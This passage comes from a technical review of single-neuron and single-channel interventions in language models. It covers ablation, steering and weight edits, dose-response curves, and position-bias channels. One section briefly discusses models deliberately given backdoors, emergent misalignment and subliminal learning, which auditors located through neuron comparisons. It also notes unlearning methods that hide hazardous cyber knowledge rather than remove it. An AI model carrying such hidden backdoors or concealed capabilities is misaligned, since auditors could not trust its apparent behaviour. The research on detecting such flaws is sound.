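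The sign matters here too. Llama's neurons are gated, and this neuron's activation is negative whenever its gate is open. The neuron therefore adds the reverse of its output vector, and the reversed vector promotes "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure counts individual occasions, so a neuron could still add one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, contrary to the view that each layer uses its own coordinates.

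Their results on facts are less encouraging for someone who hopes to change a single neuron, because making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could read how the model recalled it, but understanding what a neuron contributed did not mean that changing it alone would change the answer.

### How many neurons a model needs

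The sparsity result from Goodfire covers one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it found the smallest share of neurons that could be kept on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token, which supports part of Goodfire's case. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold. The same happened in every family of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token.

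| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

However, larger models usually start with a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller absolute amount, and part of the increase may come from holding them to this stricter limit. On the other hand, Bushnaq argued about autoencoders that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because low losses take far more compute to reach. The same reasoning applies to pruning neurons, so a 2.9% rise may reflect a larger decline in ability than it seems to.

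The Qwen figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen at each layer, or 7.8%, but left the shared expert untouched. According to inneratom-ai, including the shared expert raises the share kept to about 18%, which implies that the shared expert has about 500 neurons. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, it had to keep 12% of them to stay within the same limit, which is still sparse.

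Expert neurons may also be unusually easy to interpret. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee used simple classifiers restricted to a few neurons and found expert neurons consistently less polysemantic than those of dense models. The gap widened as the router chose a smaller proportion of experts. This may be partly because an expert's neurons process only the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this test on the Qwen model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

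These counts don't settle whether neurons have one main job. At the end of November, inneratom-ai was still preparing a study to test Cammarata's 90% figure. They also don't show how many neurons matter for a particular behaviour, because they cover everything the model needs to predict a token. Llama 3.1 8B needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement when the attention heads stayed in place. But if a prediction involves hundreds of thousands of neurons, many others could offset or duplicate a change to one of them.

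### When a neuron's effect is predictable

For an intervention, it matters whether changing the neuron has the same effect wherever it fires. Much of the dispute over neurons' roles, however, is about whether a person can describe a neuron. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes several standards that researchers use, including whether a unit has a short description and whether it plays a single causal role. The same unit can meet one standard and fail another.

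For a small change in a neuron's activation,

change in behaviour ≈ change in activation × g

where g is the slope of the behaviour in the direction of the neuron's output vector, in that particular context. The output vector is fixed, but g is not, because later layers respond to the whole residual stream. A neuron is a good candidate if g has the same sign and a similar size in all the contexts where the neuron is active.

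The J-lens estimates an average of this slope when the behaviour is a token's logit, leaving aside the final normalisation. It does not measure how much the slope varies. If activating a neuron raised the logit of "John" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowered it by 1 in the other half, the average would be +1, the same as for a neuron that always raised it by 1. The average also includes contexts where the neuron never fires. A clear result from the lens is therefore a good reason to test a neuron, but the test has to measure the effect separately in different contexts.

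Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the strength at which it was added. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. These results show that a model's response at one strength may not predict its response at another, and that two changes that work separately may not work together. Hewitt deliberately searched for these vectors, so they do not show that neurons' output vectors commonly behave this way.

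A neuron with a short description can therefore have an unpredictable effect, and one with a useful effect can be hard to describe. The "John" neuron's firing, for example, looks incoherent until one examines its output. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a 20-hour project on Gemma 2 2B, selected neurons by their causal effects and found roles, such as tracking entities, that were not apparent in the full set of neurons. The project covered only a few settings, but it suggests that one need not start with the neurons that are easiest to describe.

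Descriptions still help decide where to test. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because its inputs determine when the model adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. They chose neurons using descriptions, passages that strongly activated them, and J-lens results. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods.

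### Checking a candidate neuron

Both the positive and negative activations of a neuron need examining. Cammarata's 90% is the share of poles with one main job, and every neuron has two poles. If the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each, and those two jobs could still differ. Setting a neuron to zero removes both, so someone who wants to suppress only one should collect texts from each extreme and measure the effects separately. A gated neuron, such as the "again" neuron in OLMo, can produce a positive activation in two ways, which also need separate samples.

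Weak activations need a separate check, because a neuron's meaning can broaden as its activation falls. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even neurons that strongly indicate one concept respond to others, and that each concept tends to occupy its own range of activations. Even if removing weak activations has little effect on an average text, it could still change a particular behaviour. To check, one can divide a neuron's activations into bands, sample texts from each and compare the effect of the same change across them. If the effect reverses in the lower bands, one might restrict the intervention to strong activations.

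Rare contexts are the hardest to cover. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes, which a short list of examples could easily miss. If 20 randomly chosen activations all fit a description, we can be 95% confident only that exceptions make up less than about 14% of the neuron's activations. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 examples that all fit. The usual list of a neuron's strongest activations isn't a random sample, so it can't establish either limit.

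Random sampling also misses contexts that are rare in ordinary text but important in use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire's results came from, and proposed testing neurons on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. In work by Tigges and colleagues, a model given only descriptions of neurons wrote texts that activated them more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. To extend the search, one could instead ask a model for texts that activate a neuron strongly but do not fit its description, then test whether the planned change has the same effect on them.

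## Choosing how to change a neuron and by how much

Vig did not specify how to alter the units behind the fading attention, but cited a machine translation study as an example of such control. In that study, *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) set single neurons to chosen values and counted how often the translation changed as intended.

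### Changing the tense of a translation

Bau and colleagues trained 18 networks on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three reproduced the English. All were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. In each one, an encoder turned every source word into 500 numbers, which are the neurons in this study, and a decoder wrote the output from them.

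"Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation" starts from the expectation that separately trained networks develop similar neurons for whatever matters most in translation. One of its rankings therefore scores each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network. The paper tests this ranking by setting neurons to zero in an English–Spanish network and measuring BLEU, a translation quality score from 0 to 100. Zeroing the top 50 neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3. Many of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence.

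Controlling a translation required neurons tied to one property, so for this they ranked neurons differently, by how well the activation at a source word predicted (for example) the tense of the translated word. They then replaced the best neuron's activation at that word:

new activation = μ_from + β(μ_from − μ_to)

Here μ_from is the neuron's average activation for the current wording and μ_to is its average for the desired wording. A β of −1 gives exactly μ_to, and more negative values overshoot it.

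| Property changed | Neurons changed | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tense, past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Tense, present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

When Bau and colleagues tried to turn present into past, only 8% of the verbs stayed in the present, but in another 42% of cases the source verb no longer corresponded to any word with a tense. Changing the neuron was therefore better at removing the old tense than at producing the new one. The best setting for tense lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. For number and gender, changing more than five neurons did not help, and Bau and colleagues suspect that the networks spread these properties more widely.

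The activation needed also varied greatly. One example sentence changed from past to present tense when the tense neuron was set to −1 in the Russian network, −20 in the French one and −50 in the Chinese one. A standard LSTM neuron can only produce values between −1 and 1, so the decoder had never received anything like −20 or −50 in training.

### Five ways to change an MLP neuron

In a transformer, an MLP neuron with activation a adds a × w_out to the residual stream at each token. An intervention can change the activation, the residual stream or the weights.

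| Intervention | Formula | Change in the residual stream | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate | a → 0 | −a × w_out | Those where the neuron fires |
| Clamp | a → v | (v − a) × w_out | All chosen tokens, whether or not it fires |
| Multiply | a → s × a | (s − 1) × a × w_out | Those where it fires |
| Add the output vector | x → x + c × w_out | c × w_out | All chosen tokens, equally |
| Edit the output weights | w_out → w_out + d | a × d | Those where it fires, in every text |

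Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 0.5 and 4 at three tokens and rarely exceeds 4. Clamping it to 4 gives 4, 4 and 4. Multiplying its activations by 2 gives 0, 1 and 8. Adding four times the neuron's output vector has the same effect as activations of 4, 4.5 and 8.

Ablation is the mildest of these changes, because most neurons are near zero on most tokens. Replacing the activation with its average instead of zero also changes it on tokens where the neuron is inactive, though usually not by much. Clamping to 4 uses a value that the neuron does reach, but it would very rarely reach 4 at every token of a text. One can avoid this by clamping only at selected tokens, as Bau and colleagues did with a single source word.

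Multiplying a neuron's activation cannot activate a silent neuron, and it pushes the strongest activations furthest outside their normal range. It keeps activations in the same order, which suits a unit that encodes a graded quantity such as position. In a gated neuron, such as the OLMo neuron for "again", it strengthens both the positive and negative effects.

Adding a neuron's output vector bypasses its inputs, so the model behaves as if the neuron had fired in contexts where it never would. In GPT-2, subtracting the vector usually imitates an activation the neuron can't have, because GELU never goes below about −0.17. In newer models, whether to add or subtract the vector also needs checking. For example, the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe has its effect through negative activations, so adding its output vector would make "John" less likely.

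A weight edit is permanent and needs no extra code while the model runs. Doubling w_out has the same effect as doubling the activation. Adding a different vector d to w_out gives the neuron a new effect without changing what activates it, so the change is largest where the neuron fires most strongly. Raising the constant b in the neuron's input makes it fire on more tokens.

### Pushing every neuron in one model

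The largest collection of single-neuron interventions uses the fourth method, adding the output vector. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers took each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, pushed the model along that neuron's output vector and then against it, and asked "Who are you?" each time. The amount added was

c = ± α × r / (length of w_out)

where r is the median length of the residual vector after the neuron's layer, measured over the prompt's tokens except the first. Dividing by the length of w_out makes every push in a layer equally long, at α times r. The researchers began with an α of 1.25. If the reply was incoherent, they tried 1, then 0.75, then 0.5, and kept the strongest coherent reply.

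These changes are very large. If the added vector is perpendicular to the existing one, an α of 1.25 makes the result √(1 + 1.25²), or about 1.6, times as long. The next normalisation scales the vector back down, so everything the model had already computed at that token shrinks to about 62% of its usual size. An α of 0.5 shrinks it to 89%. A single neuron normally supplies only a small part of the residual stream, so the added vectors are probably far larger than what the neuron adds by itself.

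In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed up, for example, it answered that it was a smallpox virus. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. Counting retries, the researchers generated about 1.9 million replies. They retried each push at most three times, so the strongest setting must have failed to give a coherent reply in at least 38% of cases.

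The evidence doesn't support reading the library as a catalogue of what each neuron represents. The published method has no comparison with random vectors of the same length, which might also produce strange identities. Each neuron's reply also comes from the highest strength at which the reply was coherent, so two neurons with similar replies may have needed very different strengths.

The first limit listed for the library is that it uses only one prompt, and a neuron may act differently on others. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when the researchers changed only how they batched prompts. Batching can slightly alter a computer's rounding, which probably matters when two possible next tokens are nearly tied. The clearest personas were more stable, with 536 of 580 reappearing in all three batch layouts tested. Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, assigned all the labels,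 and no person checked them.

In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen tried the same four strengths on Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, and also pushed some neurons in pairs. Breen chose neurons adaptively and focused on later layers, so the collection can't show how common such replies are.

### Selecting neurons before pushing them

Shone and Dunlap chose a behaviour and had either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons that fit it. The selection required no labelled examples or further training, yet the resulting vectors steered about as well as trained methods. Neurons may therefore be a convenient source of steering vectors when there is no training set for the behaviour.

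However, successful steering does not show that the neuron normally controls the behaviour. The added vector acts at tokens where the neuron would have been inactive, and many other neurons may usually push the model in the same direction. Ablation is the better test of what the neuron does by itself.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron before and after finetuning, using models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad examples leads to wider misbehaviour, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. Finetuning mostly reused the neurons' existing functions, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. A description written for the original model may therefore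 still be useful after finetuning, but the neuron's effect on a particular behaviour would need retesting.

Their results on unlearning are a reason for caution when judging any such change. Unlearning methods train a model to forget something, in this case hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested lowered the model's scores but appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Where the forgetting generalised, it seemed to depend on a mechanism much like a backdoor. Likewise, a model that stops giving an answer after someone ablates a few neurons may still contain what it needs to produce that answer.

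### Finding a set of units that work together

If one neuron has too little effect, the obvious next step is to change several. Choosing the best ones individually and adding up their changes can fail badly. Suppose two units feed the same later computation, and changing them by s₁ and s₂ alters the logit of the right answer by

2s₁ + 2s₂ − ½(s₁ + s₂)²

With s₂ at zero, the best s₁ is 2, which raises the logit by 2. The same is true of s₂ when s₁ is zero. But setting both to 2 changes the logit by 8 − 8 = 0, whereas the gradient at zero would have predicted a gain of 8.

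Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, looked for such effects in Llama 3.2 3B as it translated English words into French. They used a gradient method close to RelP to find the 16 units with the highest expected benefit, then tested units sampled from these 16. Some of the tested units lowered the logit of the correct answer. The response to increasing strength was often curved, and the best strength differed considerably between units. For pairs of units from different layers, giving each unit a different strength worked best.

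The "neurons" here are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, the same unit that Kadir and colleagues removed one at a time. Ernst and colleagues changed them only at the last token of the prompt. For each coordinate they calculated

a′ = average activation with ten worked examples − average activation without examples

and added s × a′, where s is a strength for that coordinate. Scaling by a′ means that an s of 1 corresponds to the average shift that the examples themselves produce.

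The method starts by setting the strength s to 1 for the coordinates with the highest estimated effects and to 0 for the rest. It then measures the slopes again with those changes in place, adjusts the strengths, and replaces some of the coordinates if others now look better. It repeats this for up to 50 steps while limiting how many coordinates can have a non-zero strength. It aims to raise the probability of the correct first token, not just its logit, because a change could raise many logits at once without making that token more likely.

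Across 12 tasks and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, changing 1 to 64 coordinates, fewer than 0.1% of the total, was usually enough to make the model perform a task without any examples. The method did better than a standard steering vector that changes thousands of values, and often matched putting ten examples in the prompt. When only a few coordinates could change, spreading them across layers worked clearly better than keeping them in one layer. On a separate benchmark of open-ended writing about several hundred concepts, the method needed more coordinates to match other recent steering methods.

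A head's output has no privileged basis, so the small number is weak evidence that the model itself represents each task in a few units. The interventions are still effective in the model tested.

### When a weight edit is a form of steering

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics. Qwen often repeated the same lines of reasoning until it ran out of tokens. In November 2026, they reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that Astra had repaired Qwen by changing 0.016% of its weights without gradient training, raising its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

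Takehi and colleagues presented this as evidence that language models can read and write weights directly. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objected that Astra had made the Qwen edit much as a human engineer would, not by working it out from the raw numbers. Astra wrote Python programs and could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems or texts.

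The edit itself is simple, as Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. Subtracting the average residual vector on the productive texts from the average on the looping ones, and scaling the result to length one, gave a "loop direction" u. Astra then changed the output vectors of 64 MLP neurons in each of layers 15 and 19:

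w_out → w_out − 6(u · w_out) × u

The dot product u · w_out is the amount of u that the neuron adds per unit of activation. If it was 0.1 before the edit, it is −0.5 afterwards. Neurons that had pushed the model towards looping now push it away five times as strongly, and their effects in all other directions stay the same. Summed over the edited neurons in a layer, the extra addition to the stream is

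−6 × (amount of u those neurons would have added) × u

One could get exactly the same result without changing the weights, by calculating the number in brackets at each token and adding that multiple of u while the model runs. The edit therefore steers the model along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the context. Astra chose the neurons that added the most u on looping text, so the steering is strongest where the model is likely to be looping.

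Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. They improved the edit further by training a separate vector to set how strongly to push at each token. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's real answers. Barry kept the direction and chose the neurons and their strengths by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. The goal was to find the smallest changes that would push looping tokens away from u and barely move productive ones. With eight neurons per layer, Barry's edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, while Astra's scored 50.9% in the same tests.

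A weight edit can also amount to adding the same vector at every token. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained only the weights with the largest gradients in the same Qwen model. The changes were concentrated on one internal value in each of the first three layers, and each of these values was nearly constant from token to token. If such a value is always about k, adding d to the weights that multiply it adds roughly k × d at every token. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave the same accuracy as an edit confined to those values. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's raised the MATH-500 score to 62.2%, 10 points above Astra's edit alone, so the two edits did not just have the same effect.

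The Qwen edit mostly removed an obstacle to an ability the model already had, and neither result means that a few neurons contain mathematical ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited Qwen model scored 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode switched off. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

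Some weight edits don't reduce to pushing along one direction. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a method that finetunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another copy towards its opposite. The edit is then

new weights = old weights + k × (weights of first copy − weights of second copy)

where k sets the strength. The researchers used this to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Because finetuning can alter when neurons fire as well as what they add, no single vector will generally reproduce the result.

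### Choosing a strength from a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve shows how a behaviour changes as the intervention gets stronger. The strength needs a scale suited to the unit. For an MLP neuron, 1 can sensibly stand for a typical strong activation in contexts where the behaviour occurs, which makes a strength of 5 easy to recognise as unnatural. The curve should include both directions and several small values. Near zero, it should have roughly the slope that the gradient predicts, and the point where it departs from that slope shows up to what strength attribution scores are reliable.

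Bau and colleagues, for example, found a neuron in their English–Spanish network that was negative for plural nouns and positive for singular ones. They varied its value while the network translated "The interested parties".

| Neuron's value | Translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 to 0 | Las partes interesadas | Plural, correct |
| 0.125 | La parte interesada | Singular, as intended |
| 0.25 | Cuestion interesada | Singular, but a different noun |
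| 0.5 to 1 | Gran útil | Singular, but nonsense |

The useful range is narrow, and a test of grammatical number alone would have missed its upper end, because the output stayed singular even when it became nonsense. One therefore needs a second curve for whatever should stay the same, such as translation quality, perplexity on ordinary text or accuracy on unrelated tasks.

The response was more gradual in Astra's trials on Qwen. Astra changed every neuron in the two layers and tested each strength of change on a new batch of practice problems.

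| Multiple of the loop direction removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (unedited model) | about 9% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 48% |
| Random direction, as a control | 12.5% |

Each step raised accuracy by less than the one before, and part of the difference between 43% and 48% could be chance because the batches differed. The random-direction control matters more than the exact shape of the curve. If a random direction had also raised accuracy to 40%, it would have meant that almost any disturbance could break the loops and that choosing the loop direction made little difference.

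Where a curve levels off, the lowest strength on the plateau is usually the better choice, because a higher strength adds risk with little benefit. With up to 32,768 tokens per answer, Syed's edit scored 46.7% at half strength and 45.6% to 45.7% at full strength, so half strength was enough.

An average curve can also hide how individual prompts respond. Suppose ten prompts each switch abruptly from one answer to another, the first at a strength of 1, the second at 2, and so on up to 10. A strength of 5 then has its full effect on half of the prompts and none on the other half, but the average rises by 10 percentage points per step, which looks like fine control. Plotting some prompts separately shows the abrupt switches.

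It is also unsafe to assume what happens between tested strengths. Hewitt trained a vector for four tasks, and its effect on any one of them would have appeared and disappeared as the strength increased. Hewitt advises expecting a network to respond to any intervention in a complicated way and putting the effort into evaluation. Anyone using an intervention should at least read a sample of outputs at the strength they intend to use.

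The chosen strength then needs to be tested on new prompts. If a researcher tries twenty strengths on the same 100 prompts and keeps the best, its score will be partly luck. Barry adjusted the settings of the linear program on 128 separate problems and reported results only on problems not used for fitting or tuning.

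## Cases of changing attention through single units

*Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* (2024) comes close to carrying out Vig's proposal. Yu, Jiang and colleagues scaled one residual channel to change how a model's attention depends on position, then measured whether the model answered questions better. They published a revised version in 2025.

### Scaling a channel that tracks position

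Language models often use information at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle, which researchers call being "lost in the middle". Yu and colleagues studied this mainly with key-value retrieval. The prompt lists pairs of random strings, then gives the first string of one pair and asks for the second. General knowledge doesn't help, so the task tests only whether the model finds the right pair.

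Yu and colleagues ran Mistral 7B on lists of 50 pairs and measured the attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. Early layers attended mostly to the start or end of the prompt, regardless of where the requested pair was. In layers 15 to 20, attention followed the requested pair but was stronger when the pair was near either end of the list. Accuracy showed the same U-shaped pattern. When they doubled the attention weights on the 25th pair, the model retrieved that pair more often and the others about as often as before. Attention therefore affects the answer on this task, unlike in some of the text classifiers that Jain and Wallace tested.

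#### Two sources of position information

Mistral encodes position with RoPE, but the causal mask also provides information about position because it lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A token with 500 others before it averages over more values than a token with five, and later layers can use the difference.

To separate the two sources, Yu and colleagues stopped the requested pair from attending to any earlier text except the first token. They did this only up to layer 8, to make the pair look as if it came first. Attention to a pair in the middle then rose in layers 15 to 20, almost to the level of a pair at the beginning, although they had not intervened in those layers. Giving the pair the rotary position of the last pair helped less, and giving it the position of the first pair lowered accuracy when it was near the end.

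The experiment shows that information from the early layers contributes to the U shape. This information may not be only about position, because the change also kept earlier pairs from mixing into the requested pair, which might make the requested pair easier to recognise.

#### Searching for the channel

Yu and colleagues assumed that some of this information would appear in single residual channels whose values rise or fall steadily along the text. Their search has five steps:

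1. Average the residual stream over 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens, so that the effects of particular words mostly cancel. Ignore the first 30 positions, where values are often extremely large.
2. Fit a cubic curve to each channel's average value h(p) at position p, and keep the channels whose curve only rises or only falls in more than a quarter of the layers.
3. Rank these channels by smoothness, measured as ∫|h″(p)|² dp, where a lower number is smoother, and keep the best ten.
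4. Scale each of the ten in turn and calculate the model's loss on 100 retrieval prompts, with the answer at various positions. Choose the channel with the lowest loss.
5. Try scale factors of 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, and again choose the lowest loss.

This takes about ten minutes, whereas testing every channel of a model with 7 billion parameters would take nearly three days.

The search selected channel 213 in Mistral. Its value at a token drops if the token can no longer attend to the preceding text, but hardly changes if one alters the token's rotary position, so it mainly reflects the causal mask. Yu and colleagues also found a steadily changing channel in a small model without position embeddings.

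They then tested whether the channel affects attention. In layers 15 to 20, they subtracted 0.3 from the channel at the tokens of a single pair, which makes that pair look earlier in the list. Attention to the pair rose above the level of the first pair, whether or not the prompt asked for it.

#### Why the scale factor changes the balance

The effect follows from the way a score adds up. Leaving out the rotation, the channel contributes roughly

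s × h(p) × (q · w) / (σ√d)

to the last token's score with token p. Here s is the scale factor (1 in the unedited model), q is the query, w is the channel's column in the key matrix, σ is the normalisation scale and d is the length of the query. As with the coordinates in Vig's drawing, only the variation between keys affects the attention weights. Suppose this term is higher by 1 at the first pair than at a middle pair. It then multiplies the first pair's weight, relative to the middle pair's, by 2.7. A factor of 0.5 reduces this advantage to 1.6, a factor of 0 removes it, and a factor of −1 turns it into a disadvantage of 0.37.

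Experiments on Vicuna 7B, a finetuned version of LLaMA-2, are consistent with this. Positive factors shifted attention towards the beginning and negative ones towards the end, and accuracy was highest with factors between 0.5 and −1. This is the graded control that Vig had in mind, but over a model's preference for the beginning of a text rather than over how attention fades in one head.

In early trials, scaling the channel in every layer or every module made performance unstable. Yu and colleagues therefore limited the change to the middle layers (10 to 25 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen models) and to the attention from the last token. At each step, the model uses the scaled channel to recalculate the last token's query and all the keys it is compared with. All other tokens use the original queries and keys. With the extra calculation, LLaMA-2-7B took 32 minutes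 instead of 22 to process 500 long retrieval prompts.

#### Results and failures

On lists of 140 pairs, average retrieval accuracy rose from 82.3% to 97.5% in Gemma 7B and from 50.7% to 65.9% in MPT-30B, but fell from 71.0% to 53.9% in LLaMA-2-13B. The other five models improved. In a second test, models answered a question about one relevant document hidden among 20. Accuracy rose from 31.3% to 40.6% in LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 59.5% to 60.9% in Mistral.

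The averages conceal a trade-off, which is visible in the results for Qwen1.5-7B at five positions of the relevant pair or document:

| Test | Beginning | Second | Middle | Fourth | End | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, original | 100.0% | 97.2% | 84.6% | 60.0% | 56.4% | 79.6% |
| Retrieval, scaled | 97.2% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 76.6% | 94.4% | 92.5% |
| Documents, original | 72.4% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 51.2% | 54.4% | 56.8% |
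| Documents, scaled | 67.4% | 55.2% | 53.6% | 56.0% | 59.4% | 58.3% |

The model improved at later positions and got slightly worse at the beginning. The average gives all five positions equal weight, so it would overstate the benefit for anyone whose prompts usually put the important material first.

The failure in LLaMA-2-13B is surprising, because the search chose the channel and factor by their loss on the same kind of task. But the four candidate factors do not include 1, so the procedure always changes the model, even if every change makes the loss worse. Adding the unedited model as a fifth option would be an easy safeguard. The final settings also include a factor of 0.2 for Qwen, which isn't one of the four, so some tuning went beyond the search as described.

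Testing channels on calibration prompts matters more than picking one that changes steadily with position. When Yu and colleagues skipped the prompts and took the smoothest channel, accuracy on the document test was 30.1% in LLaMA-2-7B and 26.5% in Gemma, slightly below the unedited models. Scaling the two best channels together was worse than scaling one in all five models compared. Applying the change to every token's attention hurt four of the five but helped LLaMA-2-7B, which reached 44.0%. These comparisons make it unlikely that any change would help, though a randomly chosen channel would have been a cleaner control.

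Side effects appear small on the reported tests. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, scores rose by 0.07 to 0.59 percentage points in the three models tested. On a task that involves putting events in order, two of these models' scores did not change and the third's rose by about one point. But all three initially scored below 30%, so harm would be hard to detect on this task. These tests did not include LLaMA-2-13B, the model with the clearest failure. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, that model's average rose from 29.1 to 30.4, but its score on questions about several documents fell from 14.6 to 9.6.

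Yu and colleagues note that newer models such as Qwen2.5 are nearly perfect on retrieval tasks of this kind, which leaves less to gain. Later work suggests that the channel is only part of the explanation. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, derive U-shaped profiles from the combined effects of the causal mask, the residual stream and position encoding. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) finds a U shape in GPT-2 and Qwen2 models even before training, so no single trained channel can be its only source. *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (2026) reduces the bias without finding a channel. It scales the position embeddings by a different factor in each layer, which raised Vicuna's average retrieval accuracy by 11.2%.

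### Disrupting large query and key values

A residual channel influences all the heads in a layer at once. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, instead changed query and key coordinates, the units in Vig's drawing. They called a coordinate massive if its size, measured over all the tokens of a prompt, was more than five times the average for its head. In Llama, Gemma, Qwen and other models with RoPE, the massive coordinates have similar index numbers in different heads and belong to slowly rotating pairs. GPT-2 and three other model families without RoPE lack this pattern, so it probably has little to do with the coordinates Vig noticed.

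To find out what the large coordinates do, Jin and colleagues replaced the largest entries of the queries and keys with an average value. They did this only while the model processed the prompt, because continuing while it generated the answer would have destroyed its ability to write. As a control, they replaced small entries in the same way. They tested tasks that depend on the prompt, such as finding a number in meaningless text or judging a film review, and tasks that depend on facts the model learned in training. The table shows part of the results for Llama 3 8B.

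| Task | Original | Large values replaced | Other values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 76.9% | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| Finding a 6-digit number | 100% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 95.4% | 11.0% | 95.4% |
| Which country a city is in | 99.4% | 88.2% | 99.4% |
| Facts about art | 93.5% | 64.0% | 93.0% |
| Facts about celebrities | 95.0% | 73.0% | 95.5% |

Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. Replacing the large values with zero or the minimum did about as much damage as replacing them with the average. Jin and colleagues conclude that the large values are crucial for using the context and much less important for recalling facts.

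The coordinates clearly matter, but the contrast between context and memory is less certain. Film reviews are either positive or negative, so guessing would score about 50%, and a score of 11% suggests that the model often failed to produce a usable answer. On the same reviews, perplexity rose to about 80, and the share of distinct word pairs in the output fell from about 0.9 to 0.1 because the model was repeating itself. The city questions need only a yes or no. Gemma's score on them fell from 99.7% to 76.4%, so it lost almost half of its advantage over guessing.

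The control is also weaker than it looks. Large entries dominate the dot product, so replacing them changes the attention scores far more than replacing the same number of small ones. A fairer control would alter other coordinates until the scores changed by a similar amount.

Changing the large coordinates only at the prompt's tokens could itself cause some of the damage. Suppose these coordinates add 10 to the score of every key. The addition cancels in the softmax as long as every key has it. If the prompt's keys lose it and the keys of newly written tokens keep it, the model almost stops attending to the prompt and attends to its own output instead. It would then ignore the context and repeat itself even if the large coordinates carried no information about the context. The published results do not rule this out.

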